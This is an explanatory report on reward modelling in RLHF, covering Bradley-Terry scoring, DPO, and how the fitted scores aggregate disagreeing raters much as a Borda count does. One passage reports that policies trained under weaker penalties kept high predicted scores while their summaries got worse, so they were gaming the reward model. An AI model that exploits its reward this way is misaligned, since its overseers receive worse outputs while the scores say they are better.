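# Aggregating rater preferences in reward models: the Bradley-Terry method, the stability of preferences, and whose preferences are learned

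## What happens between a rater's choice and a trained language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows raters pairs of answers to the same question and records which answer they choose. The developer then fits a scoring function, called the reward model, to these choices and trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Raters are usually paid contractors, and the literature also calls them annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action, which here means every possible response.

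A developer first trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with fragments about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and RLHF is one part of it.

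### Why comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how good an attempt was. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks for which nobody knows how to specify a reward, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple formula for such a task will often reward behaviour that its writer didn't want. Demonstrations help only when a person can perform the task. However, people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or perform themselves.

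In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and used it to train the agent. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, because the reward function could score the rest.

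The original case for asking raters for comparisons instead of scores was partly a claim about people and partly a matter of numerical convenience. Christiano and colleagues reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Their controlled test used a program that gave perfect answers in place of human raters, so it measured only how well a learner does with each kind of signal. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made them hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

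*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Summarisation already had an automatic measure, ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. Length explains some of the gain, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, but raters still preferred a larger feedback-trained model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

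Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from a single task to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. In both OpenAI projects, the training signal came from comparisons, but the teams still used absolute ratings on seven-point scales to evaluate finished models.

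### One comparison, step by step

Before collecting comparisons from raters, the developer usually trains the base model to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then generates the responses that raters compare.

In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, a young man posts that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants advice. The post is the prompt, $x$. One model's summary mentions the girl, the beach, and his questions about what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. Suppose a rater compares the two side by side, following written instructions that a good summary conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it, and picks the second.

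Each choice adds one row to the dataset: the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The standard training formula uses only these three items. It doesn't take into account how long the rater hesitated, why they chose that response or who they are. In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues also let people judge two clips equally good or impossible to compare. The fitting treated equally good clips as an even split, and pairs that couldn't be compared were discarded.

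Larger projects collect comparisons faster by asking for rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt as one unit. A strict ranking also cannot record circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which could show up only in separate comparisons.

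The reward model typically begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developer replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training then adjusts the network so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score above the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices by assuming that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. After training, the network can score responses that no rater has seen.

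To test how faithfully a reward model reproduces human preferences, Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits that improved a summary, then checked which version scored higher. Their larger reward model favoured the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human judges. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the model's figure fell to 62.6%, while the judges' figure was 76.4%. The model favoured longer summaries much more strongly than the people whose choices it was trained on.

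### Training the policy against the score

The last step changes the language model. For each prompt the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in these papers usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developer does not maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

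Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $D$ is the set of training prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's responses, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model carries a penalty of about $2.3\beta$.

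The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses $\beta^{-1}$ in the same place, so a larger $\beta$ permits more movement in that survey and less in this report.

The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

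$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The ideal policy is thus the reference model with each response reweighted by its score. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta=0.1$. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

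Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to the sort on which the reward model was trained. They also trained policies under progressively weaker penalties and asked raters to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, then got worse even though their predicted scores did not fall. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

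### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can read the exact solution backwards. If each reward function has a best policy, then a policy also tells us the reward function for which it would be best:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is nearly impossible to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a row and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between their scores. The resulting formula for the chance of the rater's choice contains only the policy and the reference model, so the developer can fit the policy to the rows directly. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with most weight on the pairs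 that the current policy orders wrongly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO still penalises straying from the reference model, but does so implicitly. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based training. Lambert recounts that developers of openly available models widely adopted it from late 2023.

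DPO removes the separate reward model, but it uses the same rater comparisons and makes the same assumption about how choices arise from scores. If that assumption misdescribes a divided group of raters, removing the reward model does not correct it.

### Where human comparisons are still in use

In 2022, post-training relied mainly on human comparisons. It now also uses two other sources of reward. The first is an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running tests on code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking an answer does not settle how much to reward style or length. The second source is another language model that judges responses. It may compare them using written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or score each one against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria whose scores add up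 to a reward.

Lambert reports that Tülu 3 was first instruction-tuned on about a million examples, then trained on about a million preference pairs, and finally trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on only about ten thousand prompts. The training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for step-by-step reasoning, put far more weight on checkable problems, but its last stage mixed them with general preference reward models. Lambert sees preference training as the stage that mostly settles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

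*JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer. It also cites work in which policies trained with rubrics followed instructions better than policies trained with preference reward models, so the share of comparisons could shrink further. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though it notes that they disclose little about the process.

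That lack of disclosure makes it hard to know how many human choices went into training a current commercial model. The number can't be inferred from a count of preference pairs, since language models can generate both the pairs and the verdicts. Human comparisons probably make up a smaller share of the total training signal than they did in 2022. They remain most relevant for open-ended answers, where raters also have the most room to disagree.

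### Combination, stability and source

Suppose a second rater reads the two beach summaries and picks the other one. The reward model must still give each summary a single number. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. When raters hold different values, fitting the model combines their preferences by some rule. Even if every rater had firm and lasting views, we could still ask what that rule is and whether it is a good one.

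Raters may not have settled preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning inherited from control engineering the assumption that a reward stays fixed, whereas people's preferences change with experience. The training data can't show whether a rater's preferences are stable. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but the remaining disagreement could come from people with settled but opposed opinions, or from people who would have answered differently the next day. A better way of combining answers might help if the opinions are settled, but otherwise it would be combining answers that may not express any preference.

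Even if raters' answers were stable and fairly combined, they would still be the answers of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers, rather than to broader human values.

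## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn choices into scores?

A rater picks one of two responses, but a reward model outputs a number. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two by treating each choice as a comparison of two hidden scores with random error added. This gives a formula for the probability of each choice. The developer then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

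### From hidden scores to probabilities

Suppose each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true score $r(x,y)$, called its utility. A rater's impression of a response is its utility plus a random error. Given two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the rater picks the one that makes the better impression. The rater therefore picks $y_1$ whenever $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1$ is smaller than the difference in utility, $\Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$.

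The probability of that event depends on how the errors are distributed. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the two errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that a Gumbel error falls below a value $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Suppose the error on $y_1$ happens to be $t$. Then the rater picks $y_1$ if the error on $y_2$ is below $t+\Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging this over all values of $t$, weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and substituting $u=e^{-t}$ gives

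$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Lambert also presents the model in an older form, in which each item has a positive strength $p=e^{r}$ and beats another with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. The odds of a win are then the ratio of the two strengths. If raters choose one response three times as often as the other, the preferred response has three times the strength, and its score is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

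Gaussian errors lead to Thurstone's version of the model. If the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 1, the probability is $\Phi(\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two versions are hard to tell apart for most purposes. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time and Thurstone's version predicts 91%.

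The choice of Gumbel errors is therefore not based on findings about how people read. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the logistic form to mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit, for which it cites work on rating game players. In their general model, Halpern and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with any increasing function that makes the probabilities of the two choices add up to one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case of a broader probabilistic model, under particular distributional assumptions.

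### From tournaments to responses

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the Gaussian version in 1927. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the logistic version to rate chess players in tournaments where not everybody had played everybody else. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is usually named, arrived at it independently in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Christiano and colleagues drew on Luce's work when they fitted rewards to people's choices in 2017.

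Chess players have long records of games, and so do the language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes. Sun and colleagues cite figures of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward model training, a response typically appears in only one comparison, and a single win or loss is not enough to estimate a separate score for each response.

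Reward modelling avoids this problem by computing the score from the text. A comparison between two summaries then affects the scores of all summaries that the network represents similarly. Statisticians had used the same method since the 1970s to predict a competitor's strength from its features before it had competed. The drawback is that a response's score depends heavily on which responses the network represents similarly, and only slightly on what any rater thought of that response.

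### Fitting the scores

For each row of data, the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the rows are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these numbers. Maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms, so the loss for one row is

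$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)=\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big)\Big)$$

Both forms are common. The minus sign inside the exponential matters, because without it training would raise the score of the rejected response.

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training on each comparison raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.50, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases, so the choices that the model had rated least likely change it most.

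If every rater prefers the same response in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so no finite gap is best. In practice, the other data, the limits of the network and short training limit how far apart the scores move. Lambert notes that developers usually train a reward model on its data only once, to avoid overfitting.

### What the scores leave open

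The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal result and allows a different shift for each prompt. So if an answer about cooking scores 3 and an answer about tenancy law scores 1, the cooking answer isn't necessarily better.

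This does not affect the ideal policy of the previous section, because a constant added to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the normalising term $Z(x)$ removes. But a developer who compares scores across prompts relies on the network's extrapolation, since no rater compared those answers. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would put the scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues tried this in simulations and found that it gave better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar.

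The unit of the score is also relative to the size of raters' errors. If all utilities and errors doubled, every choice would stay the same. A gap of 2 could therefore mean that one response is far better, or that it is slightly better and raters were very careful. The gap measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much they care about the difference.

### Three responses that the model can't fit

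Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, judging each pair the same number of times. They choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. Odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or a 90% chance that a rater picks A. The observed odds for A over C are only 1.5 to 1, so no set of scores reproduces all three figures. With the average score set to zero, the scores that minimize total loss are about 0.495 for A, 0 for B and −0.495 for C.

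| Pair | Raters' choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 62% |
| B over C | 75% | 62% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |

A wins exactly 67.5% of its comparisons in both the data and the fitted model. But the model gets the individual contests wrong, making A against C the most one-sided of the three when it was the closest in the data.

Raters can produce exactly the percentages above even if each of them has a firm and consistent ranking. For example, 60% might rank the responses A, B, C, while 15% rank them C, A, B, another 15% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them C, B, A. The model fits poorly because it uses one scale for people who hold four different rankings.

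### What the model assumes

*From Approximation to Emergence* calls the Bradley-Terry model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The model's derivation relies on several assumptions, and any one of them can fail without the others.

The model puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale. Raters may care about accuracy, tone and length, but the model assumes they trade these off the same way in every comparison. Suppose raters judge two equally accurate answers by tone, but switch to accuracy when one answer contains a mistake. One number per response may then fail to capture their choices, because how they judge a response depends on which response it is paired with.

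A single scale also makes preferences transitive, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. The model requires more than transitivity, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the exact condition. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. For any three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the paper's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and the sum is about 2.08. The choices in the table contain no such cycle, since majorities prefer A to B and C, and B to C. Their sum is still about 1.79, so transitive majorities don't guarantee that the model fits.

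Another assumption is that a response's utility doesn't change with the time of day, the rater's mood or the response beside it. Any such influence counts as error. For example, if raters tend to pick the response on the left and the developer randomises the positions, this tendency adds noise and pulls the fitted scores closer together.

The errors for the two responses must also be independent, which is doubtful when the responses are very similar. If two summaries are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, raters will nearly always pick the clean one, because whatever they feel about the rest of the summary applies equally to both. This near-unanimity produces a large gap between their scores, perhaps larger than the gap between a good summary and a mediocre one written in a different style. Errors can also be correlated across comparisons. A rater who consistently prefers bullet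 points will repeat the same "error" many times, and the loss treats each repetition as new evidence.

Finally, the model treats raters as interchangeable. The utility $r(x,y)$ has no subscript for the rater, so differences between raters' tastes have to go into the error term. Sun and colleagues draw a rater at random from a population and assume that this rater always gives the same answer, based on the common utility plus a personal bias. If the biases are independent Gumbel draws, the result is again the Bradley-Terry formula. They add that the formula can also be derived by treating the comparison itself as random, without reference to the rater.

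### Wavering and disagreement give the same score

The two derivations describe very different groups of people. Suppose 100 raters each compare A with B once, and 70 choose A. In the first group, every rater leans towards A but wavers, and would choose A on 70% of occasions. In the second group, 70 raters would always choose A and the other 30 would always choose B. Both groups produce 70 rows in which A won and 30 in which B won, and in both cases the total loss is

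$$70\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+30\log(1+e^{\Delta})$$

The loss is smallest when $\Delta=\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85. It doesn't include who made each choice, so the score gap can't depend on which group supplied the data. Any mixture of the two groups would give the same gap, such as one where half the raters always choose A and the rest choose it 40% of the time.

Agreement between raters doesn't separate the groups either. Two raters drawn at random from the first group give the same answer 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), and so do two raters from the second group if it is large. A developer can tell the groups apart only by asking the same rater the same question again. A rater from the first group repeats the earlier answer 58% of the time, and a rater from the second group always does. An ordinary preference dataset has one judgement per pair and no record of who made it, so it doesn't show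 whether raters repeat their answers.

A poor fit can be a sign that raters disagree, as it was for the four firm rankings in the earlier example. But a good fit does not show that they agree, because disagreement that follows the Gumbel pattern also fits perfectly.

The score gap is the same for both groups, so training pushes the policy towards A equally strongly. In the first group, A is modestly better for everyone, but in the second, training towards A gives 30 people an answer they consistently reject.

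### How well the model fits real choices

There is very little direct evidence on this. To repeat the check in the table, a researcher needs the percentage of raters who prefer each response in a pair, for several pairs that share responses. Most training data contain only one judgement per pair, and the pairs rarely share a response.

Dong and colleagues study how a reward model's excess loss depends on the features from which it computes scores. Crude features lose information because many different responses share the same feature values. Finer features can distinguish more responses, but they also lead to more comparisons that no single scale can reconcile. The researchers split the excess loss into these two parts and measured both on three datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. The part caused by irreconcilable comparisons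 grew as the features became finer, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

This shows misfit in data from real people, but the team derived the joke and sushi comparisons from each person's own ratings or ranking, so each person's comparisons are transitive by construction. The misfit must come from pooling people with different tastes, as it did with the four rankings above. The experiment can't show whether individuals choose in circles when they compare responses one pair at a time.

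*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested circular preferences using a model that gives each response several numbers instead of one. On four sets of circular preferences, this model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63% of them. However, the team built the circles themselves by switching criteria between pairs of responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model had rated responses on honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. For example, A might rank above B on honesty, B above C on helpfulness, and C above A on honesty. The result confirms that a single scale can't represent a circle, which the arithmetic already guarantees, but it doesn't show how often raters produce one.

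Zhang and colleagues' other comparison used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is accepted as better. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, moving from one number per response to several raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3%. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose much less, from 90.6% to 91.9%, and the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead on the safety and reasoning questions. They present these gains as support for richer preference models, but the extra numbers may simply make the network easier to train. Circular preferences are not the obvious cause, because the benchmark fixes one right answer for each pair.

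### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend reward modelling without claiming that the Bradley-Terry probabilities are correct. A developer mostly wants to know which response is better. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leads to the same answer, so errors in the predicted percentages don't affect the choice as long as the order is right. The three-response example supports their argument, because the fit misses every percentage by about 13 points but still ranks A above B and B above C, as the majorities do.

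If only the order of the responses matters, the Bradley-Terry model is just one way to get it. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, then used the classifiers' log-odds as scores. In more than 12,000 experiments with six base models, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models and were more robust to wrong labels, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

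These experiments used simulated choices rather than human raters. Existing reward models supplied the "true" scores, and the team added errors that became more common as the scores got closer, so there was a single correct scale from the start. The results are good evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss has no special advantage under those conditions, but the experiments didn't test data from raters who want different things.

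The theory behind the defence has a similar limit, because its main guarantee applies only to a model that matches more than 85% of the labels. If a fraction $p$ of raters picks the more popular response in each pair, two raters agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' raters corresponds to $p\approx 0.84$. Even a perfect predictor of the popular choice would match only about 84% of such labels, and fewer if $p$ varied from pair to pair, so the guarantee doesn't apply to data that noisy.

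The order of the scores is also not enough for the usual form of RLHF, because the ideal policy described in the previous section depends on the size of each score gap as well as its direction. Order is enough for best-of-N sampling, the only method Sun and colleagues used to test their reward models.

The defence also assumes that a correct order exists. If raters share an opinion but waver in their choices, it does, and enough comparisons will probably reveal it. But if 70 raters firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, calling A "correct" means adopting a rule for settling disagreements. The Bradley-Terry loss builds in such a rule. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, it ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

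## What does the model compute when raters disagree?

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and each rater ranks them consistently. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters therefore prefer A to both other responses. But if a developer collects comparisons of all three pairs from the whole group and fits a Bradley-Terry model, B gets the highest score. With C's score set to zero, B scores about 1.55 and A about 1.24.

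The fit gives the same results as the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks below it. Ten raters in the proportions above give A 12 points (two from each of six raters), B 14 points (one from each of those six and two from each of the other four) and C 4 points. Dividing by the maximum of 20 gives Borda scores of 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, which are also the average win rates if each response is equally likely to face either rival.

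Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same proportions to criticise RLHF in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Three of five people rank blue, red, green, and the other two rank red, green, blue. Most people like blue best, but red wins by 7 points to 6 if each first place earns two points and each second place earns one.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

The result holds generally, and the proof is short. Suppose the developer forms each pair by drawing two responses independently, and let $q(y)$ be the chance of drawing response $y$. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, with a response counted as tying against itself, so $P(y\succ y)=1/2$. The developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score. The average loss is then

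$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{y,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

and the Borda score of a response is its average win rate against a random draw:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\sum_z q(z)\,P(y\succ z)$$

The theorem states that if finite scores minimise the loss, they rank the responses in order of their Borda scores.

To prove it, raise the score of one response $y$ slightly and leave the others alone. For each rival $z$, the loss changes at the rate $q(y)\,q(z)\,[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)]$. The bracket is the model's probability that $y$ wins minus the share of raters who actually chose $y$. At the minimum these rates must add up to zero, since otherwise a small change to $r(y)$ would lower the loss. Dividing by $q(y)$ gives

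$$\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

So the best fit gets every response's average win rate exactly right, even if it gets individual contests wrong.

Let $f(t)=\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma(t-r(z))$, the win rate that the fitted model predicts for a response with score $t$ against the same opponents. Every term increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. By the equation above, $\mathrm{Borda}(y)=f(r(y))$ for every response $y$, so ranking responses by $r$ gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

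The example shows how this works.

| Pair | Raters' choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two fitted win rates average 60%, which matches the data. B's are 58% and 82%, which average 70%, and C's are 22% and 18%, which average 20%. But the model predicts that most raters prefer B to A, when most prefer A.

Halpern and colleagues trace the history of the theorem. The original papers by Zermelo and by Bradley and Terry contain the equation for win rates, but they and several later papers assume that the model generated the choices. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova stated the result for arbitrary preferences in "Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking" (2009). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced it to RLHF in "Distributional preference learning" (2024), which RLHF papers usually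 cite for the result.

The proof relies on conditions that real training meets only roughly. Every response must face the same mix of opponents. If the developer pairs some responses only with weak opponents, $f$ differs between responses, and the order of the scores can differ from the order of the raw win rates. The scores must also be finite, which fails if one response wins all its comparisons. Adding a small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the conclusion, because it adds another term that increases with the score. The assumption that each response can have any score is the hardest to defend, and dropping it has worse consequences than a majority losing.

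DPO fits the same loss, so under the same conditions the theorem also covers the scores implied by a DPO-trained policy. In both methods, a response's Borda score determines how far training raises its probability relative to the reference model. In the example, training multiplies the odds of B against A by about 1.4 when $\beta=1$ and by about 21 when $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model was three times as likely to produce A as B, the trained policy would still produce A more often when $\beta=1$, but it would produce B about seven times as often as A when $\beta=0.1$.

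### Broad acceptability and its price

A decent argument for choosing B is that every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, since a response does well by ranking above many alternatives, and a polarising response loses points with everyone who dislikes it. A developer who must ship one model to a very large public might reasonably want that. Borda also always respects unanimity. If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one gets the higher score, because it beats every other response at least as often and also wins their direct comparison.

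A long-standing criticism of the same rule is that it favours bland answers. Suppose A is a blunt answer that most people find more useful, and B is a cautious answer that nobody minds. B can win on points even though most raters would choose A in a direct comparison. If this happens on many prompts, training produces a model whose answers are inoffensive but seldom anyone's favourite. This might explain complaints that chatbots hedge too much, but there are other possible explanations, such as written instructions for raters to reward caution.

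A response can lose this way even when a large majority of raters rank it first. In the three-response example, B scores higher than A as long as fewer than two thirds of raters belong to the first group. More generally, suppose there are $m$ responses, the first group ranks A first and B second, and the second group ranks B first and A last. If the first group makes up a share $s$ of the raters, A's average win rate is $s$ and B's is $(m-1-s)/(m-1)$, so B wins whenever $s<(m-1)/m$, a threshold that rises with $m$. With ten responses the threshold is 90%, so A can lose even if 89% of raters rank it first.

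Whether that is unfair depends partly on how much the second group dislikes A, and comparisons don't record strength of preference. Borda counts how many responses a rater places between B and A, but that number doesn't reliably measure it either, because it depends on which responses the developer included. A rater who puts eight mediocre answers between B and A may care very little about the difference.

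### Majority-vote labels

If several raters judge each pair, a developer who wants majorities to decide can keep the Bradley-Terry loss and record only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's votes as noise.

In the example, A now beats B and C in all the recorded comparisons, and B beats C. The win rates are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so A ranks first. The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, and the theorem explains why the fit gives the same ranking. A response's Borda score is its average win rate, which equals the share of majority contests it wins when every label is a majority verdict. A response that wins a majority contest against every rival is called a Condorcet winner. A fit to majority labels always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, but a fit to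 the original labels may not.

The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The recorded labels omit the 40% who put A last, and the best-fitting gap between A and B grows from about −0.3 to infinity. Even when training keeps that gap finite, it will tend to be larger than a 60% majority justifies, and the policy will move correspondingly further towards A.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) reaches the Copeland rule another way, using a loss that weights comparisons by whether a majority agrees with them. Dong and colleagues attribute a more surprising result to the same paper, that ordinary RLHF already respects majorities if only one rater labels each comparison. If this refers to majorities among the recorded labels, it gives little assurance that the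 model follows most raters' preferences. A single vote on a pair is always the majority of that pair's recorded labels, but in the example it would go to B 40% of the time.

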